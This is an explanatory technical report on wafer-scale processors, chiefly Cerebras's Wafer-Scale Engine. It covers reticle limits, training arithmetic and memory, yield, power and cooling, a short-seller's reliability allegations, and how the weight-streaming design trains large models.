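# Wafer-scale processors for training large AI models and their effect on competition between AI labs

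## What is a wafer-scale processor, and what does training a large model require of a computer?

A wafer-scale processor is a computer chip that takes up almost an entire silicon wafer, the thin disc, usually 300 mm across, on which manufacturers make chips. An ordinary processor is a small rectangle cut from a wafer. Interest in wafer-scale processors comes mainly from artificial intelligence. Training a large AI model requires more arithmetic and memory than any ordinary chip can supply, so companies train on thousands of chips at once, and moving data between them takes time and power. In 2017 the founders of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, expected that exclusive access to wafer-scale processors would put them far ahead of Google.

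### From wafer to die

To make chips, a manufacturer slices a bar of very pure silicon into wafers and polishes them. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, describes the cycle that follows. Machines lay a thin film of material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto that layer, wash part of it away and etch the pattern into the film beneath. A chip has dozens of layers, so the cycle repeats many times. A diamond saw then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. A wafer may yield thousands of small dies or only a few dozen large ones. Each working die goes into a protective package and is sold as a chip.

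The projection step, lithography, limits how large a die can be. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced lithography machines, describes them as projection systems. Light passes through a mask (or reticle) that carries the pattern, the optics shrink the image onto the wafer, and the machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy. The standard mask measures 6 by 6 inches and the optics shrink its pattern fourfold, which, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Are Larger Reticle Sizes On The Horizon?*, limits each exposure to a field of 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². Covering a whole wafer takes a grid 12 fields wide and 10 tall, according to SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum*. Normally no wire runs from one field to the next.

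Asianet Newsable's *ASML to upgrade tools for large data center chips designed by Nvidia* reports that Nvidia and Google routinely design AI processors up to this limit. Newer machines will not raise it soon. The latest generation, High-NA, prints finer detail but shrinks the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction, which halves the field to 429 mm². ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began a joint effort in September 2026 to introduce masks twice as long, and ASML (2026) sets targets of 2031 for a pilot line and 2033 for production readiness. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* explains that even those masks would only restore the old field of 26 by 33 mm. A single die much larger than 850 mm² is therefore not on the industry's schedule.

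A wafer-scale processor gets around the limit without changing the size of the exposure. The lithography machine still prints one field at a time, but the manufacturer adds wiring across the lanes where a saw would normally cut and leaves the grid in one piece. *Cerebras Systems and the Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) describes the result as a set of die-sized regions that behave as one processor. The leading example is the Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE), made by the American company Cerebras. The newest version has an area of 46,225 mm² and 900,000 small processing cores, according to Cerebras (2026). That area equals a 215 mm square, or about 54 dies of the largest ordinary size. Every wafer has some defects, so the design must include spare parts and ways to route around defective ones.

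### What happens in training

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The weights are arranged in matrices, which belong to a stack of layers. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good.

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open-source book on training with clusters of chips, divides training into three steps. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the layers in order. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. After the last layer, the program measures how far the predictions were from the actual text. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how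 the error would change if that weight changed slightly. In the weight update, a procedure called the optimiser adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and the three steps repeat with the next batch.

Recent batches contain roughly 4 to 60 million tokens. Meta's first Llama model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, or about 350,000 updates. In ordinary training, each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the updates must happen in sequence. Extra chips can shorten a run only by making each update faster.

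The amount of arithmetic is easy to estimate. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. In the forward pass each token costs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two matrix products of the same size, as How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows: one gives the gradient of the weights, and the other gives the gradient of the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs in order to continue. That adds 4 FLOP. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the total is

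C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists the same figure for Meta's LLaMA-2 70B, a model of this size. The formula leaves out part of the work of attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the same passage. The omitted work is about T/(8d) times the formula's total, where T is the length of the passage in tokens and d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token inside it). For a model with a width of 8,000, that is about 6 percent with passages of 4,000 tokens, which is small enough to ignore in a rough estimate, but 100 percent with passages of 64,000 tokens.

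### Why one chip cannot do the job

The usual chip for this work is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, made mostly by Nvidia. A GPU with a peak rate of one petaflop per second, or 10^15 FLOP each second, would need almost 27 years to train the 70-billion-parameter model, running constantly at that rate. A thousand such GPUs would need about ten days if working together did not slow them down. In practice it does, so EleutherAI, a research group that publishes a guide to these calculations, divides the total arithmetic by the rate the chips actually achieve. At a utilisation of 40 percent (the share of peak arithmetic that the job uses), the ten days become 24.

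A single GPU has too little memory to train a large model, however long it runs. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* describes a common recipe in which each parameter takes up 16 bytes during training: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the optimiser's running averages. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 GB. An Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU, has 80 GB, so the model would fill fourteen of them before it processed any text.

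Training also needs memory for the activations, because the backward pass uses them again. How To Scale Your Model calculates that keeping every intermediate result for a 64-layer model with a batch of 4 million tokens would take about 84 terabytes. Programmers avoid most of this by storing a few results and recomputing the others during the backward pass, and by feeding the batch through in smaller portions, called micro-batches. Recomputing everything adds around 30 percent to the arithmetic, so it takes more chip time.

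### Three ways to split a model

Data parallelism gives every GPU a complete copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Each GPU runs its own forward and backward pass, and the GPUs then average their gradients so that all the copies make the same update. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the gradients alone total 140 GB per update. Software can overlap much of this traffic with computation by sending the gradients of the last layers while the GPU is still computing those of the earlier ones. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* finds that from about 512 GPUs upwards, depending on the network, computation no longer fully covers the communication time. Basic data parallelism also requires the model to fit on one GPU. If it does not fit, each GPU can store only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimiser data and fetch the rest of each layer when it is needed, which increases traffic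 by half.

Tensor parallelism cuts each weight matrix within a layer into strips and places one strip on each GPU, so that several GPUs process the same tokens together. Each GPU produces a partial result, and the GPUs must combine these results before the calculation can continue. They do this more than once in every layer, with little other work to do while they wait. Engineers therefore usually confine tensor parallelism to one server, which typically has eight GPUs on fast direct links. Extending it from one server to two cut performance by around 43 percent in the *Playbook*'s benchmarks.

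Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of layers, so one might hold layers 1 to 4 and the next layers 5 to 8. The GPUs only have to send each other the activations at the boundaries between groups, which suits the slower links between servers. With this method, going from one server to two reduced performance by 14 percent. The drawback is that GPUs are idle some of the time, because the last one waits for the first results to reach it and the first one waits for the backward pass to return. With p groups of layers and m micro-batches, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the useful time, or 22 percent for 8 groups and 32 micro-batches. Newer schedules nearly eliminate the idle time but are hard to program. Large training runs combine these methods and often add others, for instance to handle very long texts.

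### What the traffic costs

*The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the networks behind language models, separates traffic within a server from traffic between servers. Inside an Nvidia server, GPUs can exchange data over NVLink, a fast direct connection. Data sent between servers crosses the data centre's network, which is slower. Whenever GPUs have to wait for that data, their owner is paying for idle arithmetic units.

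Moving data takes more energy the farther it travels, so a processor's power use depends partly on where its memory is. Processors use two main kinds of memory. SRAM sits on the die beside the arithmetic units and is very fast, but each byte takes up a lot of silicon. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is made of stacks of denser, slower chips placed next to the GPU. On current GPUs, reading from off-chip memory such as HBM takes roughly eight times as much energy as reading from the memory inside a core, according to *TokenJoule* (2026), a study of energy use in training and inference. Calculating with data takes far less energy than fetching it from off-chip memory. Patel and Singh put one off-chip access at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules and one arithmetic operation on the chip at a few picojoules, although these figures come from a much older generation of chips and are best read as orders of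 magnitude.

Data sent to another GPU travels farther still. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) compared the energy used to move data between cores on a Cerebras wafer with that of a transfer over NVLink from an H100. The wafer used up to 74,433 times less energy per byte. This is the best result from a test that only moved data, so it can't be taken as the saving on a whole training run. The paper also limits the advantage to models that fit on a single wafer.

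That condition is hard to meet because a wafer's own memory is all SRAM. The newest WSE has 44 GB of it, with a combined bandwidth of 43.2 petabytes per second, whereas a GPU's HBM delivers terabytes per second. Some of that difference comes from the wafer's size, but even an area of the wafer equal to one large die has about 800 terabytes per second of bandwidth. However, the same area holds only about 0.8 GB, a hundredth of the HBM capacity of one H100. GPU makers can add memory by stacking it higher or placing more beside the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) points out that on a full wafer, more SRAM means less room for logic.

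### Training and inference

Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. The weights stay fixed during inference, so the computer doesn't have to store gradients or optimiser data. It runs only the forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, which fits on two H100s with little room to spare.

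The bottleneck also changes between training a model and using it to write answers. In training, the chip applies each weight to many tokens at once, so a single read from memory supports a lot of arithmetic. The same is true when a model reads a user's question. But the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip must read the weights again for each new token. With a single user, the chip performs about one FLOP for every byte it reads, and its arithmetic units are idle most of the time while data arrives from memory. Patel and Singh therefore class the writing phase as limited by memory bandwidth. Serving many users together lets the chip use each read of the weights for all of them, but each conversation also has its own stored data that the chip must read again for every token.

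### Leaving the wafer in one piece

A manufacturer usually prints several dozen large processors on one wafer and saws them apart. The buyer then spends money, power and engineering effort on reconnecting them through links far slower than the wiring within a die. A wafer-scale processor is not sawn apart, so short wires in the silicon still connect neighbouring regions, and data that would otherwise cross a cable or a network stays on the chip. Reuters' *Cerebras launches new server chip, system designed to speed AI chatbots* (2026) attributes part of the speed of Cerebras's chips to this. The difficulty for training is memory. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 GB, about 25 times what the newest WSE holds, so Cerebras keeps the weights in a separate store and sends them through the wafer layer by layer.

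## How can a whole wafer work as one chip?

Several companies tried to build wafer-scale chips in the 1970s and 1980s, but none established a lasting product. Texas Instruments and ITT worked on the idea and released nothing. The best-known attempt was Trilogy Systems, which Gene Amdahl, a leading designer of IBM's mainframe computers, started in 1980. Amdahl planned an IBM-compatible mainframe made of very large chips, each 2.5 inches (64 mm) square, and raised an estimated $230 million from backers that included Groupe Bull, Sperry Rand and Digital Equipment Corporation. Floods delayed construction of the factory and later ruined its clean room. After spending about a third of the money, Amdahl concluded that the idea would need a yield of 99.99 percent, which he expected to take another hundred years. Trilogy used the rest to buy the computer maker Elxsi in 1985. Anamartic, a British firm,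 developed a memory made of stacked wafers in 1989, but it could not secure enough silicon and closed in 1992.

### The yield problem

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work, and it falls very quickly as chips get larger. Suppose defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. A chip of area A then has A × D defects on average, and the probability that it has none at all is

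Y = e^(−A × D).

At an illustrative density of 0.1 defects per cm², a die of 8 cm², close to the largest that lithography allows, has 0.8 defects on average and a yield of e^(−0.8), or 45 percent. Trilogy's chip, at about 40 cm², would have yielded less than 2 percent, and factories in the early 1980s had much higher defect densities. An undivided wafer-scale processor of 462 cm² would have a yield of e^(−46.2), or about 1 in 10^20. Even with a tenth of the defect density, only about one wafer in a hundred would be flawless. Real defects tend to cluster, so actual yields are somewhat better than the formula predicts, but not by enough to matter here.

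Cerebras therefore designs the processor to work with defects. The formula's exponent gives the expected number, about 46 per wafer. A defect in a core usually means switching off the whole core, so smaller cores waste less silicon. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) calculates the loss for the WSE-3, the version of Cerebras's processor released in 2024. Its cores measure about 0.05 mm² each, so 46 defects disable at most 2.3 mm² out of 46,225, or 0.005 percent. An Nvidia H100 has cores of about 6.2 mm². A wafer of 72 H100 dies would have 59 defects at the same density, and they could disable about 360 mm², roughly 160 times as much. Makers of ordinary chips also sell partly defective dies with the bad sections turned off, but those dies have far fewer and larger sections.

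*Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that the WSE-3 contains 970,000 cores, of which Cerebras enables 900,000. The 70,000 spares are about 1,500 times the expected number of defects. Each core holds only around 49 kilobytes of the wafer's memory, so little memory is lost when a core fails. The cores form a grid in which each one exchanges data with its neighbours. Extra connections route data around a dead core and bring a spare into its place, so the grid still appears complete and regular to software. This approach would have been much harder for Trilogy, because a mainframe processor is made of many different circuits that each need their own backup, whereas any core on a Cerebras wafer can do the work of any other.

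Some of this rerouting happens in the factory. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras orders a custom set of masks for the upper layers of wiring in each batch of wafers, because wafers in the same batch tend to have similar flaws. Random defects differ from wafer to wafer, so the configurable connections on the chip presumably route around those. As a result, nearly all the wafers TSMC makes for Cerebras are good enough to go into a machine. By comparison, Xie and colleagues put the yield of dense processors near the size limit at well below 50 percent before any salvage.

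The extra masks add substantially to the cost of each wafer, and the very small cores use silicon less efficiently than the large arithmetic blocks of a GPU. Cerebras was slow to publish the arithmetic rate of its chips. Gwennap, in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*, attributes the delay to the design's lower rate per watt and per unit of area compared with leading GPUs, although its total rate is enormous.

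### Wires between the printed fields

The working cores on a wafer can act as one chip only if data can move between the printed fields. The WSE-3 has 84 identical fields in a 12-by-7 grid. Cerebras and TSMC use the lanes between them, called scribe lines, for wiring. On an ordinary wafer, these lanes hold test structures that nobody needs after the wafer is cut.

According to Kundu and colleagues, the wires across a scribe line, the boundary between two fields, give the cores on either side the same bandwidth as neighbouring cores within one field. A program can therefore treat the boundary like any other part of the grid, which is the main reason a wafer can work as one chip.

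The advantage ends at the edge of the wafer. Xie and colleagues call off-wafer networking the weakest part of the design. The WSE-3 can exchange only 150 gigabytes per second with the outside, while a single H100 has links of up to 900. The newest version has direct links to other wafers that carry 300 gigabytes (2.4 terabits) per second. Tom's Hardware puts the bandwidth of the on-wafer network at 53.4 petabytes per second, almost 180,000 times that of the direct links.

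### Mounting tested dies on a wafer

TSMC's System-on-Wafer process makes a wafer-sized processor another way, from ordinary dies. The manufacturer saws the dies apart, tests them, and mounts the good ones close together on a wafer-sized carrier that holds the wiring between them. The carrier is much easier to make without faults because it needs neither transistors nor the finest layers of wiring, where most chipmaking defects occur. Tesla used this method for Dojo, its training computer.

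Testing the dies first removes the yield problem almost completely. At the 45 percent yield calculated above, a wafer of 72 large dies gives about 32 good ones, so filling a carrier with as much processor silicon as a WSE would take nearly two wafers, which is expensive but predictable. The carrier can also hold different kinds of dies. In 2025 TSMC announced SoW-X, a version that places HBM alongside the processors, with production then scheduled for 2027. Cerebras can't do this on a single piece of silicon, because HBM requires a different manufacturing process. But every signal between two dies on a carrier has to go down into the carrier and up again, through connections that are larger and fewer than wires on a chip. A carrier full of processors also draws as much power and gives off as much heat as a wafer-scale chip, so it needs similar power delivery and cooling.

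### Power and cooling

A WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts, and its circuits run at around 1 volt. Power is voltage times current, so the wafer needs roughly 25,000 amperes. An ordinary processor can receive its current from the edges, but on a wafer the current would have to travel more than 10 cm through thin metal to reach the middle, and the voltage would drop on the way. At 25,000 amperes, a resistance of only four millionths of an ohm lowers the voltage by 0.1 volts, a tenth of the supply, and turns 2.5 kilowatts into heat.

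Cerebras brings the current in at right angles to the wafer. Xie and colleagues describe the arrangement in the CS-3, the machine built around the WSE-3. Twelve power supplies deliver electricity at 50 volts, which keeps the current low for most of the way. Circuit boards then step the voltage down to 12 volts. Behind the wafer, 84 converters, one for each printed field, reduce it to 1 volt just before the current enters the silicon, so no part of the wafer is far from its supply.

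The other face of the wafer is for cooling. Nearly all of the 25 kilowatts turns into heat, an average of more than 50 watts per square centimetre. Cerebras ruled out air cooling. Large air-cooled chips use a vapour chamber, a flat sealed box in which a liquid evaporates over the hot spots, condenses elsewhere and flows back through a wick. In a box 21.5 cm across, the wick cannot return the liquid fast enough and dries out. The CS-3 instead pumps water through fine channels in the back of a copper plate pressed against the wafer.

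The water must not heat up too much as it crosses the plate, or the far side of the wafer would run hotter than the near side. Cerebras therefore pumps about 100 litres per minute, enough that 25 kilowatts warms the water by less than 4 °C. With the flow per kilowatt that Nvidia specifies for its large GPU racks, the rise would be nearly 10 °C. The water also has to be cold. It enters at about 21 °C, whereas Nvidia's racks can use water at up to 45 °C, which data centres in many climates can supply for much of the year without refrigeration. Cerebras's data centre in Oklahoma City has a large chiller plant to cool the water. The high flow also requires bigger pumps and pipes, though Xie and colleagues expect the next system, the CS-4, to use about the usual flow.

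### Expansion and packaging

Heat also creates a mechanical problem. A chip normally sits on a circuit board, connected by hundreds or thousands of small joints, and the board expands more than the silicon when they warm up. The difference is typically about 13 millionths of their length per degree Celsius. If both warm by 50 °C, the edge of an ordinary large die, 14 mm from its centre, shifts by about 0.01 mm relative to the board, and the joints can flex that far. The edge of a wafer-scale processor, over 100 mm from its centre, shifts by about 0.07 mm. Kundu and colleagues explain that this would break some of the connections in a conventional package.

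Cerebras joins the wafer to the board with a flexible connector instead of solder. The connector conducts electricity and absorbs the sideways movement. The copper cold plate on the other side of the wafer is polished so that the two can slide against each other while staying in contact. Clamps hold the board, connector, wafer and cold plate together in a stack that Cerebras calls the engine block. No existing machine could assemble it with the required precision, so the company had to build its own tools.

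Cerebras spent nearly $200 million before it had a working system in July 2019. In the prospectus for its share offering, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders write that they failed for a long time and that nobody knew how to power a chip of this size without melting the board, or package it without cracking it. They say the hardest problems were new because no earlier project had got far enough to encounter them. The company presented the WSE-1 in August 2019 and delivered its first systems in 2020.

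These solutions make up most of the machine's cost. Xie and colleagues estimate that TSMC charges around $20,000 for a wafer, excluding custom masks, while the parts for a complete CS-3 and its memory server cost about $450,000. Memory prices account for some of that, but the special power converters alone cost nearly as much as everything Cerebras buys from TSMC for each machine.

### Do the wafers last?

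In October 2026 the investment firm Culper Research claimed that Cerebras had never solved the expansion problem. According to Reuters' *Cerebras en baisse après que Culper a révélé une position courte*, Culper says the wafers last only 1.2 to 2.5 years in real use. ServerNews' *Culper Research* gives the range as 1.4 to 2.3 years and contrasts it with the three to five years in Cerebras's share offering documents.

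Culper alleges that Cerebras keeps idle wafers hot by making them run meaningless operations. A wafer that stays hot doesn't expand and contract, which protects the connections, but constant heat wears out the chip. Culper claims that an idle CS-2, the previous machine, draws 70 percent of its peak power and an idle CS-3 draws 80 percent. Andrew Feldman, the head of Cerebras, said in 2018 that the company had invented a new material for the flexible connector, but Culper says the material is a forty-year-old product of another firm, Paricon Technologies. Culper's evidence includes remarks by a Cerebras employee and accounts from users whose systems failed earlier than expected.

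Culper had taken a short position in Cerebras, so it profits if the share price falls, and the price fell by more than 5 percent soon after its report appeared. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Cerebras did not immediately answer its request for comment. Before the report came out, Feldman told investors in a June 2026 call that thermal expansion, power delivery and cooling were "solved years ago", according to Levi & Korsinsky's *CBRS Shareholder Investigation* (2026), a notice from a law firm looking for shareholders to represent. In November he told investors that low profit margins on hardware came from expanding production, not from poor yield, as ServerNews (2026) reports. Yield concerns new wafers, so this does not address Culper's claim about how long wafers last.

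There is little other evidence. Levi & Korsinsky note that Cerebras set aside $3.6 million for warranty claims in 2023, up from about $0.5 million in 2022. Its sales roughly tripled in the same period, so growth explains part of the increase. Kundu and colleagues, writing well before the dispute, thought the engineering problems were mostly solved but that long-term reliability still needed study. Any customer with a power meter could check the figures for idle consumption. High consumption would support Culper's account of how the machines avoid temperature swings, but only failure records from many machines could show whether they fail after two years. If a system with $450,000 worth of parts lasts two years instead of four, its hardware costs twice as much per year of use.

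### From the WSE-1 to the CS-4

Cerebras has kept its chip at 46,225 mm² in every generation while moving to finer manufacturing processes, which the industry names by sizes in nanometres.

| Processor | Year | Process | Transistors | Cores | SRAM | SRAM bandwidth | Peak arithmetic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-1 | 2019 | 16 nm | 1.2 trillion | 400,000 | 18 GB | 9 PB/s | – |
| WSE-2 | 2021 | 7 nm | 2.6 trillion | 850,000 | 40 GB | 20 PB/s | 7.5 petaflops |
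| WSE-3 | 2024 | 5 nm | 4 trillion | 900,000 | 44 GB | 21 PB/s | 125 petaflops (sparse) |
| WSE-3T | 2026 | 5 nm | 4 trillion | 900,000 | 44 GB | 43.2 PB/s | 250 petaflops (sparse) |

The CS-1, CS-2 and CS-3 each contain one wafer. The CS-4, which Cerebras introduced in 2026, holds three WSE-3T ("Turbo") wafers, which use the same silicon as the WSE-3 but run faster. The wafers stand upright in removable modules, and a thick copper bar carries current directly to the back of each one. Cerebras told Tom's Hardware that this design loses less electricity in delivery, so the machine can supply twice as much power to each wafer and run it at a higher clock speed. Cerebras plans to switch production from the CS-3 to the CS-4 in early 2027.

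The 125 petaflops listed for the WSE-3 in the table's last column is a sparse figure. It applies to calculations in which many of the numbers are zero, and it includes the multiplications by zero that the chip skips. A dense figure includes only the multiplications the chip carries out, and the large matrix products in ordinary training are mostly dense. Cerebras has published no dense figure for the WSE-3 or the WSE-3T. Its product page, *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026), lists 250 petaflops for the WSE-3T without marking the number as sparse.

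Cerebras's sparse rate assumes that the chip can skip seven of every eight multiplications, so Xie and colleagues divide it by eight to infer a dense rate of 15.6 petaflops. Gwennap's figure of 7.5 petaflops for the WSE-2 supports this estimate, because Cerebras announced the WSE-3 as twice as fast, which would make 15.

Kundu and colleagues compared two CS-3 systems with the 32 H100s that fit in a similar space. They credited the CS-3s with 250 petaflops, a sparse rate, and the H100s with 32, a dense rate, which gave the CS-3s an advantage of almost eight to one. At the inferred dense rate, the two CS-3s reach about 31 petaflops, roughly the same as the H100s. Per square millimetre of silicon, the WSE-3 would then have little more than a quarter of the H100's arithmetic rate. Tom's Hardware suggests that Cerebras may leave out dense figures because it designed the chip to benefit from zeros,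 which some software can use.

### Adding memory above the wafer

Memory capacity on the wafer has almost stopped growing. Between the WSE-2 and the WSE-3, the number of transistors rose by more than half, but SRAM increased only from 40 to 44 GB. SRAM already takes up about half of the silicon. The three wafers of a CS-4 hold 132 GB in total, while a rack of Nvidia's current Vera Rubin GPUs has 20.7 TB of HBM, over 150 times as much.

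Cerebras's next machine, the CS-5, will have a new processor, the Wafer Scale Engine 5. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours As Q4 Sales Forecast Blows Past* (2026) reports that the chip is already in system testing and that Cerebras aims to release the CS-5 in summer 2027.

Cerebras plans a larger change for the CS-6, one generation later. It intends to stack DRAM, the dense type of memory that HBM is made of, on top of the wafer that holds the cores and SRAM, which it has never done before. The company expects stacking to reduce the area the processor needs, and Tom's Hardware notes that this could let Cerebras make more processors from a limited supply of silicon. Stacking would also add a layer to an assembly that already has to carry current in through one face and heat out through the other.

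## How is a model too big for the wafer trained on it?

Training the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes about 1,120 GB of memory, but a WSE-3 has 44 GB. Cerebras can keep a small network entirely on the wafer during training, but *Scaling Up and Out* (James, 2021) puts the limit at about a billion weights. For larger models, it uses weight streaming, which keeps the weights in a separate store and passes them through the wafer one layer at a time.

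Weight streaming keeps the activations on the wafer and moves the weights, whereas tensor and pipeline parallelism on GPUs keep the weights in place and move the activations. Streaming is worthwhile only if the wafer does enough arithmetic with each weight to justify moving it.

### One update, step by step

*Training Giant Neural Networks Using Weight Streaming on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Systems*, a white paper by the Cerebras engineers Hall, Schreiber and Lie, describes how the wafer processes a model one layer at a time. A data server first sends the wafer a batch of text. An external store called MemoryX then sends the weights of the first layer. As each weight arrives, the cores multiply it by the activations it applies to, add the results to running sums and discard the weight. The finished sums become the input of the next layer. The wafer keeps every layer's activations for the backward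 pass.

After the last layer, the backward pass begins and MemoryX sends the weights a second time, from the last layer to the first. The wafer uses them and the stored activations to compute the gradients, and sends these to MemoryX as they are ready. MemoryX runs the optimiser and updates the weights, so the optimiser's data never reach the wafer.

MemoryX stores the weights at 32-bit precision and rounds them to 16 bits before sending them to the wafer, which returns the gradients at 32 bits. Because the order of the layers is known, MemoryX can send the next layer's weights while the wafer is still using the current ones, so the wafer doesn't have to wait for them. This doesn't work between updates, because the first layer's gradients arrive last and the next forward pass has to start with that layer's new weights.

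James explains how hundreds of thousands of cores share one matrix multiplication. Each token's activations are a list of numbers called features. The wafer holds them as a table, with features assigned to rows of cores and tokens to columns. Each weight connects one input feature to one output feature and arrives with an index that identifies the pair. Cores near the edge read the index and pass the weight to the row that holds the input feature, where each core multiplies the weight by that feature's values for its own tokens. Once all the weights for an output feature have arrived, a control message triggers the cores in each column to add up their partial sums. The results are spread over the wafer in the same pattern as the input, ready for the next layer.

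### The external store

MemoryX consists of ordinary servers. *Inside the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Cluster* (Lie, 2023) lists twelve for one CS-2, each with a 32-core processor, up to 1 TB of DRAM, up to 500 TB of flash storage and two 100-gigabit Ethernet connections. These processors would be far too slow to train a large model by themselves, but they can run the optimiser, which performs perhaps a few dozen operations per weight in each update, regardless of the batch size. The wafer performs six operations per weight for every token, or about 400,000 per weight with a batch of 67,000 tokens.

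The servers also have to deliver each weight matrix in two orders, by rows in the forward pass and by columns in the backward pass. Cerebras divides the matrix into blocks and distributes them in a shifted checkerboard pattern, so that every row and every column is spread over all the servers. The servers can then send any row or column in parallel without first exchanging data.

Hall and colleagues allow 20 bytes of storage per parameter, which covers the 16 bytes of the usual training recipe plus a 16-bit working copy of the weight and its index. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would take up 1.4 TB. The white paper promised stores of up to 2.4 petabytes, enough for 120 trillion parameters. By March 2024, the options that The Next Platform listed ran from 1.5 TB, for models with 30 billion parameters, to 1,200 TB, for 24 trillion. Those options provide 50 bytes per parameter,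 so the practical requirement is well above the theoretical 20. Customers choose the size of the store separately from the number of wafers.

### Many wafers, one set of weights

A single wafer sustaining 10 petaflops would need 2.7 years to train the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. To go faster, Cerebras uses data parallelism. Every wafer receives the same weights at the same time, but a different share of the batch.

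SwarmX, the network that connects the wafers to MemoryX, is shaped like a tree, with MemoryX at the root and the wafers at the ends of the branches. MemoryX sends one copy of each weight, and the nodes of the tree duplicate it at every fork. In the backward pass, each wafer returns gradients calculated from its own share of the text. The nodes add these together on the way back, and MemoryX receives a single set of totals. MemoryX therefore exchanges data with the whole cluster as it would with one wafer.

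The nodes are servers too. Each has one connection towards MemoryX, four towards the wafers and one spare, all at 100 gigabits per second. Each CS-2 has a link of 1.2 terabits per second, so four machines need twelve nodes, one for each 100-gigabit lane. Lie gives a figure of 252 nodes for 64 machines, arranged in three levels. The number of nodes grows roughly in proportion to the number of wafers, but the number of levels, and therefore the delay, grows much more slowly.

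GPUs can also split a model's weights among themselves and fetch them as needed, but together they must hold the whole model, so its size sets a minimum number of GPUs. With weight streaming, one wafer can train any model that fits in the external store, provided the activations fit on the wafer.

### When the link can keep up

Streaming adds no time if the wafer is still computing with one set of weights when the next set arrives. Let P be the number of weights, B the number of tokens in one wafer's batch, F the FLOP per second the wafer sustains and W the bytes per second its link carries. An update requires 6 × P × B FLOP, which takes 6PB/F seconds. If the weights go in twice and the gradients come out once, at 2 bytes each, the link carries 6P bytes, which takes 6P/W seconds. The arithmetic covers the traffic when

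6PB/F ≥ 6P/W, which simplifies to B ≥ F/W.

The minimum number of tokens doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model increases the arithmetic and the traffic in the same proportion. The CS-3's link carries 1.2 terabits, or 150 gigabytes, per second. If the wafer sustains 10 petaflops, about two-thirds of its inferred dense peak, the minimum is 10^16 / (1.5 × 10^11), or about 67,000 tokens per wafer. With half as many, the wafer would be idle half the time.

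Cerebras's gradients actually take up 4 bytes each. This doesn't change the minimum batch size if the link can run at full rate in both directions at once, as Ethernet normally does. In the backward pass, 4P bytes of gradients go out while the wafer performs 4PB FLOP, which again gives B ≥ F/W. If the two directions had to share the 150 gigabytes per second, the minimum would rise by a third to 89,000 tokens.

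Newer machines have not lowered this threshold. The WSE-3 roughly doubled the WSE-2's arithmetic rate, but the link stayed at 1.2 terabits per second, so the minimum batch needed to run at peak speed rose from 50,000 tokens to about 104,000. Cerebras announced in August 2026 that the CS-4 doubles both the arithmetic rate and the link speed of each wafer, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

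Every wafer needs its own 67,000 tokens, so the cluster's batch must grow with the number of wafers. A batch of 4 million tokens can keep 60 wafers busy, and one of 60 million can occupy 900. Developers can't increase the batch indefinitely. Averaging a gradient over more tokens makes it more accurate, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, the extra accuracy hardly reduces the number of updates the model needs.

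The link also sets a minimum time per update of 6P/W seconds. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this is 2.8 seconds. Training on 2 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 500,000 updates, which need at least 16 days. Sixty wafers would reach that limit, and adding more would not shorten the run. The Next Platform reported that 2,048 CS-3s, the largest cluster Cerebras supports, could train a model of this size in one day. With dense weights, the link would allow about 31,000 updates in a day, so each batch would have to contain about 65 million tokens, slightly more than the largest batches in recent use.

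In 2021 Cerebras projected that training speed would increase linearly up to 192 CS-2s, though its near-term goal was clusters of 16 and 32, according to HPCwire's *Wafer Scale to 'Brain-Scale'* (2021). Gwennap told HPCwire that nobody had tried streaming weights before, so its advantage was uncertain. By the same calculation as above, 192 wafers running at the WSE-2's peak dense rate would need 9.6 million tokens per batch, three times the 3.2 million that Hall and colleagues give for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. James's projections show larger models scaling to larger clusters. This is consistent with the calculation, because larger models can usually use larger batches.

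### What programmers no longer have to do

On a GPU cluster, programmers may have to divide the work differently for a larger model or a different number of GPUs. With weight streaming, only the batch needs to be divided. Cerebras's compiler takes a model written in PyTorch, a common programming framework, and maps it to the wafer. In its share prospectus, Cerebras says users can change the number of machines by changing one number in a configuration file.

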